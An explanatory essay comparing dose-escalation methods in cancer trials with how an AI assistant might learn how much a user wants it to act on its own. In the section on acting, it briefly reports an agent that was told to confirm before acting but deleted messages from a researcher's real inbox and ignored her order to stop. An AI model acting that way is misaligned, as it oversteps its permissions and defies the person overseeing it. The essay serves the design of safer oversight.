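# What dose-escalation trials teach about learning a user's values without harming them

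## What a dose-escalation trial does, and what learning a user's values involves

In a dose-escalation trial, doctors give a new drug to small groups of people, usually raising the dose with each group, until the side effects become too severe. These trials belong to Phase I, the earliest stage of testing in people, and their purpose is to find a dose with acceptable side effects for later trials. The statistical methods for them developed largely in cancer chemotherapy, where a useful dose is close to a dangerous one.

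Software assistants that act for their users raise a similar problem. An assistant that reads someone's email, manages their calendar and pays their bills has to find out how much that person wants it to do unprompted. One way to find out is to act and watch how the person reacts. Some of what it tries will be unwelcome, and the person it is learning about will bear the consequences. Medical researchers have spent decades working out rules for this kind of learning, and some of their failures are well documented. Which of those rules would work for an assistant depends on how similar the two problems are.

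### Why the trial has to learn from its patients

Animal studies give researchers a starting dose that they expect to be safe, but cannot establish how much a human can tolerate. Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu (2009), in *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials*, describe the typical participants as patients whose cancers have progressed despite standard treatment. Too high a dose injures these patients, and too low a dose wastes what may be their last attempt at treatment. Researchers have traditionally assumed that a cancer drug's benefit rises with its toxicity, so that the highest tolerable dose is also the most effective. That assumption explains why oncologists accept a dose "that leads to some toxic responses" for a better chance of successful treatment, as *A Novel Method for Inserting Dose Levels Mid‐Trial* puts it.

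The protocol, the trial's written plan, fixes in advance which side effects count as too severe. These are called dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs). In *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, Li, Zhou and Yan (2024) give the usual definition of a DLT as an adverse event of grade 3 or higher on a standard scale from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). Most trials count only events in the first cycle of treatment. A cohort is the group of patients who receive one dose level. The target toxicity rate is the chance of a DLT that investigators aim for, often 20 to 33 percent in cancer trials, and the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the dose at which the chance of a DLT equals that target. (Le Tourneau and colleagues note that European and Japanese trials have instead used the name for the lowest dose that a third or more of patients fail to tolerate, which makes it a misnomer.) If the target is 25 percent,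 the MTD is therefore the dose at which one patient in four has a severe side effect, and a dose that harmed nobody would count as too low.

### The 3+3 rule

The best-known procedure for raising the dose towards that level is the 3+3 design. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, trace it to a 1972 pharmacology course in Brussels. In this design, three patients receive the starting dose, and the doctors count DLTs.

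- If none of the three has a DLT, the next three patients receive the next higher dose.
- If one of the three has a DLT, three more patients receive the same dose. The dose rises only if none of these three has one.
- If two or more patients at a dose have DLTs, escalation stops, and the trial normally recommends the dose level below.

A hypothetical trial tests a drug at 10, 20, 33, 50 and 70 milligrams, using the shrinking percentage increases traditional in cancer trials. Three patients take 10 milligrams and three more take 20, all without a DLT. At 33 milligrams, one of three patients has a DLT, so three more take the same dose, and all of them tolerate it. Because only one of the six patients at 33 milligrams had a DLT, the dose rises to 50, where two of three patients have DLTs. Escalation stops and the trial recommends 33 milligrams. Of the fifteen patients, six took the recommended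 dose and six took less, perhaps too little to help them. Three took more, and two of them suffered serious harm.

How much has anyone learned about 33 milligrams from this? Rather little. Jaki and colleagues work out that when one patient in three has a DLT, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8 to 90.6 percent. With two in six it still runs from 4.3 to 77.7 percent. The rule's own arithmetic is just as loose. If every patient at a dose has the same independent chance *p* of a DLT, the trial moves on to the next dose with probability

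(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³,

where the first term covers no DLTs in three patients and the second covers one in the first three followed by none in the next three. At *p* = 0.25 the result is 0.60, so a dose exactly on a 25 percent target halts the trial two times in five. At *p* = 0.5 the result is 0.17. A dose that badly harms every second patient still passes about one time in six.

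Statisticians also object that 3+3 bases the decision at each dose only on results at that dose, without using what the trial learned at lower doses. Model-based designs, such as the continual reassessment method, instead refit a dose-toxicity curve to all the results so far. Jaki and colleagues cite a comparison in which 55 percent of patients received the best dose under Bayesian adaptive designs, against 35 percent under 3+3. Paoletti, Ezzalfani and Le Tourneau (2015), in *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, also object to the waste of data. Across 54 European trials, doctors reported some 25,000 adverse events possibly related to treatment, but the choice of MTD was based on 161 DLTs.

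The case against the 3+3 rule has limits, and the evidence on safety is mixed. In published trials, about twice as many patients received doses above the MTD under 3+3 as under the continual reassessment method, but in simulations the newer method had a slightly higher risk of overdosing. Paoletti and colleagues warn that investigators may have picked the newer method for particular kinds of drug, which would make the comparison of real trials less reliable. They also report that each method in the simulations usually found the right dose no more than 60 percent of the time, which they blame more on the small number of patients and the crude yes-or-no measure of toxicity than on the choice of design. A doctor can also run 3+3 without a computer or a statistician, whereas many practitioners, according to Li and colleagues, see a model's recommendations as coming out of a black box.

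Use of the 3+3 design is falling all the same. It was used in 96.7 percent of Phase I cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008, according to Jaki and colleagues, and in 74 percent of those published from 2020 to 2022, according to Li and colleagues. In the newest count, from a November 2026 review by Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, 3+3 was still the most common design, used in 40 percent of industry-sponsored protocols from 2021 to 2024. Another 32 percent used the Bayesian optimal interval design, in which a table drawn up from a statistical model before the trial begins shows when to raise or lower the dose. The drop from 74 to 40 percent probably overstates the change, because published results lag behind protocols by years and the newest count seems to come from a single research network, Sarah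 Cannon's. That inference about the source is based on an interview with the review's lead author in Targeted Oncology's *A Review of Early-Phase Trial Design in the Era of Project Optimus* (2025).

### Learning what a user wants

Value learning means inferring what a person wants or cares about from their answers, choices or reactions. An assistant with access to one person's email, calendar and bank account, for example, would need to learn how much that person wants it to do on its own, such as whether to draft a reply or send it, and whether to point out a clash between two meetings or cancel one of them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a scale for this, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

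One working system of this kind for programmers is *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a coding assistant that records a developer's approvals, denials and corrections and uses them to predict which future actions need a check-in. It makes the prediction with a logistic regression (a simple statistical model that outputs a probability) over 13 features of each proposed action, such as the size of the edit and the number of earlier denials. Depending on the score, the action goes ahead silently, goes ahead with a line in the summary, or waits for the developer. Five approvals on a minor file make it easier for later edits there to go ahead, and three denials on an important file make it harder. The evidence that this works is thin so far. The test used two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, over 11 file-writing operations. Hedwig stopped to check six times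 for the cautious developer, when an AI judge thought four stops were necessary, and four times for the permissive one, when the judge thought none were.

Researchers have a general formula for reading wishes off behaviour. Jeon and colleagues introduced it in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) restates it:

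P(*c* | *w*, β) ∝ exp(β · *r*(*c*)).

Here *c* is the person's choice, *w* is what they care about, and *r*(*c*) is how good the outcome of that choice is by the standard of *w*. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose our user can keep a drafted email or delete it, and keeping it is better for them by one unit. They choose at random if β is 0, keep the draft 73 percent of the time if β is 1, and keep it 95 percent of the time if β is 3. From the choice, the assistant infers a posterior over *w*, which is a probability distribution that combines its starting assumptions about the user's wishes with the data. The same formula covers a correction, a demonstration or switching the system off, because each is a choice among alternatives. In this form, the formula treats mistakes as noise around fixed wishes.

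The assistant can learn about a user's values by asking, suggesting or acting. These methods differ in how much they burden or harm the user and in how much they reveal.

Asking users what they will allow is easy and nearly harmless, but people often decline to decide in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group then blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved or refused each action as it came. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went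 through, 133 had human approval. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person may be glad of an action they never requested. But the study shows that an assistant may learn little from a stated rule about what the same person will accept an hour later.

When the assistant suggests, it prepares a specific action, and the user accepts, edits or refuses it before anything happens. Judging a real email to a real colleague reveals far more than answering a question about emails in general, and a bad suggestion takes up only some of the user's attention. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) builds a promotion ladder on this. An agent starts by watching, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then proposes actions for approval, and at the top acts alone under monitoring. To be promoted from either of the two middle rungs, it needs a low and falling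 correction rate and a person's explicit authorisation. It is demoted automatically when corrections rise. The ladder closely resembles dose escalation, though Weber and Taneja do not mention drug trials. Their pilot measured the quality of the agent's output on 40 to 60 prompts per comparison but did not test the ladder itself.

Acting gives the most realistic evidence, because the user reacts to consequences instead of a preview. But any harm occurs before the assistant can learn from the user's reaction. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Computer scientists call it exploration when an assistant picks an action partly to learn from the result, and safe exploration when it also keeps to actions unlikely to cause unacceptable harm.

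No patient in a Phase I trial knows what dose their bone marrow will tolerate, so the doctors have to give the drug to find out. An assistant can often learn a good deal about a user's values by asking before it acts, and its problem is easier in that respect.

### The correspondence and its four conditions

The proposed comparison matches the parts of the two problems as follows.

| Dose-escalation trial | Assistant learning from one user |
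|---|---|
| Dose | Intensity of action: how much the assistant does before checking |
| Toxicity | Harm to the user, from a wasted hour to a loss they cannot undo |
| Patient | User |
| Protocol | Learning rule: what the assistant may try next, given the reactions so far |

The comparison is weakest between patient and user. A trial usually raises the dose from one group of patients to the next, so what happens to the first three patients protects the fourth. But the assistant repeatedly raises the dose for the same person. Some trials do this too, and Le Tourneau and colleagues warn that it can hide cumulative effects, because it is hard to tell a reaction to the current dose from a delayed reaction to an earlier one.

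No published work seems to make this comparison directly. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web found only related work, though this was a modest effort. Some medical research draws on machine learning. *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (2020) compares its dosing method with algorithms for safe exploration, and notes that clinical trials have been an intended application of the mathematics of choosing between uncertain options since 1933. The work that applies ideas from medicine to AI concerns ethics. *Exploring or Exploiting?*, by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, examines autonomous systems that experiment on their users, and *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts AI testing on the public with the codes that govern medical research. Neither appears to discuss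 the statistics of dose-finding.

Whether the trial's safeguards would carry over depends on four conditions that dose-finding methods largely take for granted.

Dose escalation assumes that a higher dose is at least as risky as a lower one. This is usually a fair assumption for a single drug, but it can fail for two drugs together. Riviere and colleagues point out that the risks are hard to rank when one dose goes up and the other comes down. An assistant's actions may also be hard to rank by risk. A user might mind an assistant reading their private messages more than paying the electricity bill, although paying is the bolder act. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, which deals with AI in medicine, notes that even an agent that only files insurance paperwork carries substantial risk, because its errors are in someone else's system before anyone looks.

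Harm must also be visible soon enough to affect the next decision. Trials have a grading scale and staff who look for harm, but they still miss some of it. Paoletti and colleagues cite the cancer drug ceritinib, where 62 percent of patients treated at the MTD needed a lower dose after the third cycle, too late for a rule that counts only the first cycle. A user may never learn that the assistant turned down an invitation they would have liked to accept.

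The people must also resemble one another, or results from the first six patients are little help in predicting how the seventh will respond. Of the 491 new trial designs that Riviere and colleagues catalogued, 66 explicitly allow for differences between patients. Users differ too. Among the 21 programmers whom Shukla and colleagues surveyed, 11 wanted check-ins at key milestones, two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected came up, and the rest had other preferences. An assistant that learns from a single user avoids this difficulty, but it still depends on that user being much the same in March as in January.

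Last, the treatment must not change how its effects are measured. A drug that damages bone marrow does not alter the way a laboratory counts blood cells. An assistant, by contrast, can affect the same person whose reactions it uses as measurements. Weber and Taneja concede that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend occasionally inserting test items to tell the two apart. In a system like Hedwig, the problem could compound, because each approval makes similar actions more likely to go through silently, which leaves fewer reactions to learn from.

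## A trial whose model advised a higher dose after two toxic reactions

The best-known model-based alternative to the 3+3 rule is the continual reassessment method (CRM), which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced in *Continual reassessment method* (1990). Each time the method refits its curve, the next patient gets the dose whose estimated chance of a DLT is nearest the target. The motive was partly ethical. In *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (2010), O'Quigley and Conaway argue that older designs give too many patients a dose that is too toxic or, more often, too weak to help. They describe the CRM's aim as giving each patient the dose that the investigators would have named as the MTD if the trial had ended just before that patient joined.

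### How the method picks a dose

Before the trial starts, clinicians write down a guess at the chance of a DLT for each dose. Statisticians call this list of guesses the skeleton. A curve with one adjustable number, *a*, then ties the guesses together. In the common "power" version, which Sweeting, Mander and Sabin (2013) set out in *bcrm*, the formula is

chance of a DLT = (starting guess)^*a*.

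The guesses lie between 0 and 1, so a value of *a* below 1 raises the estimate at every dose and a value above 1 lowers it. One patient's result at one dose therefore changes the estimates for all the other doses.

The updating is Bayesian. Each possible value of *a* starts with a weight, and these weights form the prior. After each result, the statistician multiplies every weight by the probability of that result under that value of *a*, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The new weights are the posterior. Averaging the curve with these weights gives an estimated chance of a DLT at each dose.

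Take a trial with four dose levels, starting guesses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35, and a target of 0.25. To keep the arithmetic short, let *a* be 0.5, 1 or 2 with equal weight (real trials use a continuous range). Three patients take level 2 and none has a DLT. If *a* is 0.5, the chance of a DLT at level 2 is the square root of 0.10, or 0.316, and three good results in a row have probability (1 − 0.316)³ = 0.32. If *a* is 1 the probability is 0.9³ = 0.73, and if *a* is 2 it is 0.99³ = 0.97. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48. The estimate for level 3 is then

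0.16 × 0.447 + 0.36 × 0.20 + 0.48 × 0.04 = 0.16.

| Dose level | Starting guess | Average estimate before any patient | Estimate after three good results at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Level 4's estimated DLT risk is now nearest to 0.25, so the method moves from level 2 straight to level 4 for the next patient, though nobody has taken level 3. The three good results are weak grounds for the jump. Even if level 2 caused DLTs in 30 percent of patients, three patients in a row would avoid one about a third of the time. Most of the jump comes from the shape of the curve, which the clinicians' guesses fixed in advance.

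O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher justified using such a simple curve by arguing that it only has to be about right near the target dose. The method concentrates patients around that dose, and their results correct the estimate there. This is a good argument once a trial is near the MTD. But while doses are still rising, the dose under consideration is often one that nobody has taken, and its estimate depends on the guesses. The prior matters as well. O'Quigley and Conaway recall that the 1990 paper suggested a simple default prior for trials with no more than six doses, and that when others used it in more complicated trials the results could be "alarming".

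### From 10 to 25 milligrams

*Critical aspects of the Bayesian approach to phase I cancer trials* (Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer, 2008) compares the CRM with the paper's own approach, using data from a real trial in which the CRM had gone wrong. The trial had 15 possible doses, from 1 to 250 mg, and a target toxicity rate of 30 percent. The starting guesses put the MTD at 50 mg, but the first patients took 1 mg, and a rule limited each increase to one dose level.

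*Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Oron and Hoff, 2018) reports that sixteen patients took doses of up to 10 mg without a dose-limiting toxicity. By then the model's estimate of the maximum tolerated dose had risen to 100 mg, and the researchers agreed to skip two levels, 15 and 20 mg, and go directly to 25 mg. Both patients who took that dose had dose-limiting toxicities. With these results included, the model's recommended dose for the next patients was 40 mg.

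(Accounts of the trial differ by one patient. Oron and Hoff's count makes 18 in all, while *NBG*, a tutorial for a dose-finding software package, enters only 17, apparently because it leaves out one patient at 5 mg.)

The recommendation follows from the shape of the model's curve, not from a software fault. The starting guesses were 1 percent at 1 mg, 2.5 percent at 10 mg, 5 percent at 25 mg, 17 percent at 40 mg and 30 percent at 50 mg. For the power curve to put the risk at 25 mg as high as 50 percent, *a* would have to drop to about 0.23. But that value also puts the risk at 34 percent for 1 mg and 43 percent for 10 mg, and at those risks the chance of all sixteen earlier patients avoiding a DLT would be only about 1 in 3,000. With these starting guesses, the curve cannot stay almost flat up to 10 mg and then rise steeply by 25 mg. The fit is therefore a compromise, and the sixteen patients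 without DLTs influence it more than the two with them. A value of *a* near 0.65 fits the whole record about as well as any. It gives a 14 percent risk at 25 mg, where both patients had just had DLTs, and 32 percent at 40 mg, which is nearer the target than any other dose on the list.

The skipped doses made this worse. Nobody had taken a dose between 10 and 25 mg, so there were no results from that range to show where the risk began to climb. The slow start also contributed, because it had produced many good results at doses far below the model's estimate of the MTD, and these revealed little about 25 mg.

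Two DLTs in two patients are not overwhelming evidence that 25 mg is too toxic. If the true DLT rate at that dose were exactly the 30 percent target, both patients would have a DLT 9 percent of the time. A statistician could reasonably want more data before ruling the dose out, but collecting those data at 40 mg is much harder to defend.

### What a second parameter changed

The investigators paused the trial, ran simulations and replaced the model. Their new curve was a two-parameter logistic one:

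log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + e^β × log(*x* / *d*\*).

Here *p* is the chance of a DLT at dose *x*, and *d*\* is a fixed reference dose. The parameter α sets the risk at *d*\*, and β sets how steeply risk rises with dose. Because α and β can vary separately, the curve can stay low up to 10 mg and still rise sharply by 25 mg.

Neuenschwander and colleagues also changed the rule for choosing a dose. The CRM's usual rule treats an estimate five points above the target as no worse than one five points below. Their rule divides the possible risks into ranges, such as underdosing, target dosing, overdosing and severe overdosing, gives each range a penalty, and chooses the dose with the lowest expected penalty. Sweeting and colleagues point out that two doses can have nearly the same average estimated risk but differ considerably in the probability that the true risk is unacceptable. A related approach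 caps that probability.

With both changes, the recommended dose on the same data was 20 mg. When *NBG* refits the two-parameter model to the trial and keeps the nearest-to-target rule, the recommended dose stays at 25 mg. It falls to 20 mg only under a rule that penalises overdosing more than underdosing. The reconstruction is inexact, because its prior treats the two parameters as independent and other statisticians devised its penalising rule later. Still, it suggests that the more flexible curve prevented the increase and that the heavier penalty on overdosing lowered the dose.

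The nine remaining patients all took 20 mg, one of the two doses the trial had skipped. Two of them had DLTs, and 20 mg became the trial's recommended dose. Oron and Hoff calculate that the original model, given the complete data, would still have selected 30 mg. Nobody took 30 mg, so the trial cannot show which model was closer to the truth.

Statisticians disagree about whether the extra parameter is generally worth having. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, advise that a one-parameter model tends to escalate faster and exposes patients to more risk on the way, while a two-parameter model may take longer to reach the maximum tolerated dose and can be difficult to fit. Sweeting and colleagues add that the two-parameter model becomes unstable when nearly everyone takes the same dose, and that its estimates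 for untested doses come mostly from the prior. Neuenschwander and colleagues found that the two approaches performed similarly over many trials, so their case for the second parameter depends mainly on avoiding recommendations like the one for 40 mg.

### Coherence, and why the proof did not help

In *Coherence principles in dose-finding studies*, Cheung (2005) calls a design coherent if it never raises the dose right after a patient has a toxicity and never lowers it right after a patient has none. This trial violated that principle by going from 25 to 40 mg after two DLTs.

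Yet statisticians have proved that the unmodified CRM is coherent, as Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017) note in *Toxicity-dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*. The proof holds because a DLT shifts weight towards lower values of *a*, which raises the estimated risk at every dose. If the patient was taking the dose with estimated risk nearest the target, every higher dose was already at or above the target, since otherwise it would have been nearer. The DLT moves those higher doses further from the target, so the nearest dose must now be the patient's dose or a lower one.

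The proof assumes, however, that the patient was taking the dose the model recommended. Oron and Hoff explain that this trial had started far below that dose and had not yet reached it. The two DLTs lowered the model's estimate of the MTD from 100 mg to 40 mg, which was still above the 25 mg the patients had been taking.

The four-level example can reproduce this episode. Suppose the doctors distrust the jump to level 4 and keep the next three patients at level 2, where all three do well. A seventh patient at level 2 then has a DLT. The model's estimates of DLT risk become 0.16 at level 2, 0.27 at level 3 and 0.41 at level 4. Its recommendation drops from level 4 to level 3, which is still higher than the dose that just injured someone. The doctors' caution created this gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. *A Review of Dose Finding Methods and Theory* (Cheung, 2015) reports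 more generally that a design that escalates by a fixed schedule until the first toxicity, then switches to the model, can lose coherence if the schedule is too slow.

Newer designs have the problem too. Wages, Iasonos and colleagues show by simulation in *Coherence principles in interval-based dose finding* that the Bayesian optimal interval design, now the main alternative to 3+3 in industry protocols, is not coherent. Interval designs compare the DLT rate so far at the current dose with a fixed range. If nine patients have tolerated a dose and the tenth does not, the rate is 10 percent, which is below a typical range, so the dose goes up. In Oron and Hoff's simulations of an older interval design with seven doses, 87 percent of trials contained at least one incoherent step.

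Raising the dose may be the right decision statistically, because one DLT in ten patients is decent evidence that a dose is below a 30 percent target. Cheung concedes in the 2015 review that coherence is an ethical requirement and may not lead to efficient estimates. It is also a weak requirement, since giving 25 mg to two more patients would have satisfied it.

### The rule against skipping doses

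Oron and Hoff describe a trial in which every dose change was coherent, yet half of the 22 patients had DLTs. The trial, run at the M.D. Anderson cancer centre and published in 2004, tested a drug combination in men with prostate cancer. It used a one-parameter CRM with six dose levels, a 30 percent target and no rule against skipping levels. The first six patients took level 3 without a DLT. The next group went straight to level 6, where three of four patients had DLTs and the investigators cut the group short. They went down to level 4, where five of six patients had DLTs, and then back to level 3, where three of six did.

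The investigators recommended level 3. When Oron and Hoff reran the model on the final data, it selected level 2, with an estimated toxicity risk of 28 percent, compared with 43 percent at level 3. Level 2 had never been tested. The trial's consulting statistician could not recall why the investigators had overruled the model.

Statisticians had proposed a remedy in 1995, a rule that the dose may rise by no more than one level between groups. Another M.D. Anderson trial published in the same year followed it. That trial reached level 3 of 4 after two uneventful steps and stayed there, with DLTs in seven of the remaining 23 patients, almost exactly the 30 percent target. The two trials tested different treatments with different starting guesses, so the contrast cannot prove that the rule made the difference. But it is easy to see how the rule would have helped in the first trial. Three of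 the first four patients above level 3 had DLTs at a dose three levels up, and under the rule they would have taken level 4 instead. (Level 4 turned out to be very toxic as well, so the rule might have spared them less than the raw numbers suggest.)

A no-skipping rule holds patients below the dose that the model recommends, and that gap allows an incoherent recommendation later. A trial that limits the size of each step therefore also needs a ban on raising the dose immediately after a DLT, whatever the model recommends. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander describe statisticians adding such a ban to a related design.

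### The average trial and the unlucky one

The best evidence for the method is a review by Iasonos and O'Quigley (2014), *Adaptive dose-finding studies*, of 53 cancer trials published between 2003 and 2013 that used the CRM or a close relative. A typical trial tested five doses on 25 to 35 patients over two years. On average, 18 percent of patients had DLTs, which is below the usual targets. Even at doses above the MTD, the average rate was 36 percent. About 39 percent of patients took the MTD, and 74 percent took the MTD or a dose one level away from it. Iasonos and O'Quigley conclude that the review confirms the safety of these designs.

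The 18 percent is reassuring about harm across trials, though an average can hide a trial in which half the patients had DLTs. The 74 percent is only modestly better than the 60 percent of patients who would be within one level of the MTD if they were spread evenly over five doses with the MTD in the middle. The 39 percent is a stronger result, since an even spread would give 20 percent. But both figures measure distance from the MTD that each trial arrived at, which may not be the true one, so a trial that settled early on the wrong dose would score very well.

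Simulations avoid this difficulty because the statistician chooses the true MTD. Oron and Hoff simulated CRM trials with 32 patients treated in pairs, six doses, a 30 percent target and a no-skipping rule. They counted how many of the 15 pairs after the first received the true MTD. In one favourable scenario, with 1,000 simulated trials, the most common count was 11 and the average was about 8.5, but 14 percent of the trials had a count of two or fewer, which is worse than spreading the pairs evenly across the doses. In another scenario, the true MTD was the starting dose, and the most common count was zero, with no pair after the first receiving the MTD in about one trial in five.

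Much of this depends on the order in which patients arrive. Oron and Hoff kept the same 32 simulated patients, each with a set tolerance for the drug, and changed only the order in which they joined. The results varied almost as widely as before. A few early results determine which dose looks best, the trial keeps giving that dose, and each further result moves the estimate too little to change the choice. In roughly half of the simulated trials, five pairs of patients in a row had received the same dose by the eighth pair. Trials that settled early were no more likely to have found the right dose, although investigators might take settling as a sign that they had.

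For comparison, Oron and Hoff used an "up-and-down" design, which has no model. The dose goes up after two consecutive patients without a DLT and down after every DLT. They simulated 2,000 trials, each with 25 patients, seven doses and its own randomly generated relation between dose and toxicity.

| Share of simulated trials that | CRM | Up-and-down |
|---|---|---|
| identified the true MTD | 53.0% | 51.3% |
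| gave at least half the patients the true MTD | 43.3% | 11.9% |
| gave the true MTD to fewer patients than an even spread would | 29.4% | 13.7% |
| had more than nine DLTs | 5.1% | 2.7% |

The two designs found the MTD about equally often. When the CRM went well, it served its patients much better than the up-and-down design did, but it also went badly about twice as often. The difference in safety is less clear. With four doses instead of seven, slightly more up-and-down trials than CRM trials had a high number of DLTs. The CRM's variability therefore mainly affects how many patients get a useful dose, and is little evidence that the CRM is unusually dangerous.

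Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since O'Quigley helped invent the CRM and Oron has spent years developing up-and-down designs. The simulations also leave out doctors who overrule a bad recommendation, as the investigators did at 40 mg. But the review's averages cannot refute the objection about variability, because a hospital runs one trial and its patients get whatever doses that trial happens to assign.

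Results also vary with the starting assumptions, or prior. Oron and Hoff ran the same curve with three different priors in a scenario where the highest dose was the true MTD. After 32 patients, the method had found the MTD in 29 percent of trials under the first prior, 41 percent under the second and 7 percent under the third, which expressed a strong belief that the MTD lay in the lower half of the range. The third prior did best when the MTD was one of the three lowest doses. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues recommend simulating a design under many scenarios before the first patient joins, and adjusting the prior until the clinical team is content with the design's recommendations. That would catch some bad combinations of prior and curve, provided the scenarios include a slow start followed by two sudden DLTs.

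More patients would help, but only up to a point. Cheung's 2015 review cites a proof that a design which always gives the dose it currently estimates to be best is not guaranteed to find the MTD for every possible dose-toxicity curve, however long the trial runs. A design that keeps returning to every dose can have that guarantee, but it would have to give patients doses that the results so far suggest are harmful or useless, which Cheung considers impossible within the ethical limits of a Phase I trial. Statisticians can, however, calibrate the CRM so that a long enough trial ends on a dose whose risk is within a chosen margin of the target, such as 20 to 30 percent for a target of 25 percent, as long as the trial includes such a dose.

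## A trial that changed its definition of harm

Doctors in a real trial, like statisticians running a simulation, have to decide in advance what counts as a toxicity, but the doctors may later regret what they left out. Thall (2010), in *Bayesian Models and Decision Algorithms for Complex Early Phase Clinical Trials*, describes a trial he helped to design in which this happened.

### Twenty-four patients without a recorded toxicity

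The patients were about to have a stem-cell transplant, using either their own cells or a matched donor's. Chemotherapy prepares the body for the transplant. The established preparation used two drugs, busulfan and melphalan, and the investigators wanted to add a third, gemcitabine. A six-day course of gemcitabine had already proved too toxic, so they gave it on only two days and used the CRM to choose the dose. The design had these features:

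- There were ten possible doses, from 225 to 3,675 milligrams per square metre of body surface on each of the two days.
- The target toxicity rate was 10 percent. The principal investigator set it low partly because of the six-day course, and partly because the two established drugs had about that rate on their own.
- Patients joined in groups of three, up to 36 for each type of transplant, and the dose could not skip an untried level on the way up.
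- Enrolment would stop if the model gave a probability above 80 percent that even the lowest dose had a toxicity rate above 10 percent.

A toxicity meant a grade 4 or 5 adverse event (life-threatening or fatal) that affected a vital organ within 30 days of the transplant. The definition excluded harms that transplants routinely cause, such as bone marrow damage.

None of the first 24 patients had a toxicity. If each had faced a risk of exactly 10 percent, this would happen about 8 percent of the time, so there seemed to be room for more aggressive treatment. The principal investigator kept the total dose the same but spread it over three days instead of two. The new schedule quickly caused severe skin damage in the first few patients who received it, and the investigators suspended enrolment.

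The model could not have predicted this because it measured treatment only by the daily dose, which for these patients was a third lower than before. Thall and several colleagues later built a method that varies dose and schedule together. In a trial of the drug azacitidine, this method selected a three-cycle schedule, which a design fixed at one cycle could not have tested.

The gemcitabine investigators went back to two days and, at the principal investigator's request, added more doses to the list. After 28 patients with donor transplants had completed their evaluation, the doctors became worried about grade 3 skin reactions and grade 3 mucositis (painful sores in the lining of the mouth and gut) at the higher doses. Until then, these events had not counted as toxicities if treatment could clear them up within two weeks. The doctors began counting them and raised the target toxicity rate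 from 10 to 15 percent. Many more patients at the higher doses now had a recorded toxicity, and the CRM's recommended dose fell sharply.

### The harms the model never received

The algorithm was working correctly, and an invented example shows why its recommendation fell so far. Suppose ten patients take a high dose. None suffers organ damage, but three have severe mouth sores that heal within ten days. The original definition doesn't count the sores, so the toxicity rate is 0 percent, below the 10 percent target, and the dose should go up. The new definition counts them, so the rate is 30 percent, twice the 15 percent target, and the dose should come down. The higher target alone would have allowed higher doses, so the wider definition must have caused the fall in the real trial.

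The doctors had reason to exclude some reactions from their original definition of harm. Preparing for a transplant makes most patients ill, and counting every bad reaction could have put even the lowest dose over a 10 percent target and stopped the trial at once. But the doctors cared more about mucositis and skin damage than their definition implied, a mistake that was probably hard to see beforehand and that they discovered by looking at patients. The relevant facts were in their records all along, but the model received only a yes or a no for each patient.

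Changing the definition of harm in the middle of a trial is uncomfortable, because investigators could choose a definition that gives them the answer they want. In this case, the change made the trial more cautious. An institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on people, also had to approve each redesign. The three-day schedule had needed the same approval, so review did not prevent the skin injuries. Thall says the team designed the trial five times, and he concludes that most early trials cannot be designed optimally "until after they already have been carried out".

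### Weighing harms by severity

A yes-or-no definition can also make the opposite error and treat tolerable harm as grave. Thall describes a method that he and Bekele developed for a trial of gemcitabine and radiation in patients with soft-tissue sarcoma, a cancer of tissues such as muscle and fat. Three oncologists gave a numerical weight to each grade of each side effect. Grade 4 suppression of the bone marrow received 1.5 without fever and 6 with it, because fever makes the condition life-threatening. The original list did not separate these two cases, and the oncologists raised the distinction only when they had to choose numbers. Severe fatigue received 0.5 and severe nausea 1.5. The sum of a patient's weights is the total toxicity burden.

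To set a target for this burden, the statisticians showed the oncologists 16 imaginary groups of four patients and asked whether they would raise, repeat or lower the dose after each. The statisticians set the target at 3.04, the average burden of the groups for which the oncologists would repeat the dose. In one group, with a burden of 2.25, all four patients had severe marrow suppression without fever, along with severe fatigue or nausea. The three oncologists agreed that they would raise the dose, although a conventional design would have recorded four toxicities in four patients and lowered it.

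The weights preserve much of the information that a yes-or-no measure discards, but averaging them can hide severe harm to one patient. If one patient in four has life-threatening marrow suppression with fever and the other three have no side effects, the average burden is 1.5, half the target. The score still omits any harm that nobody thought to list.

### Harm that arrives late

Even a good definition of harm helps little if the results arrive after the decisions have been made. Thall describes a trial that counts any toxicity in the first three months of treatment and enrols six patients a month. By the time the first patient completes them, about 18 people have joined. Thall calls a rule that waits for complete outcomes "virtually useless" at that pace.

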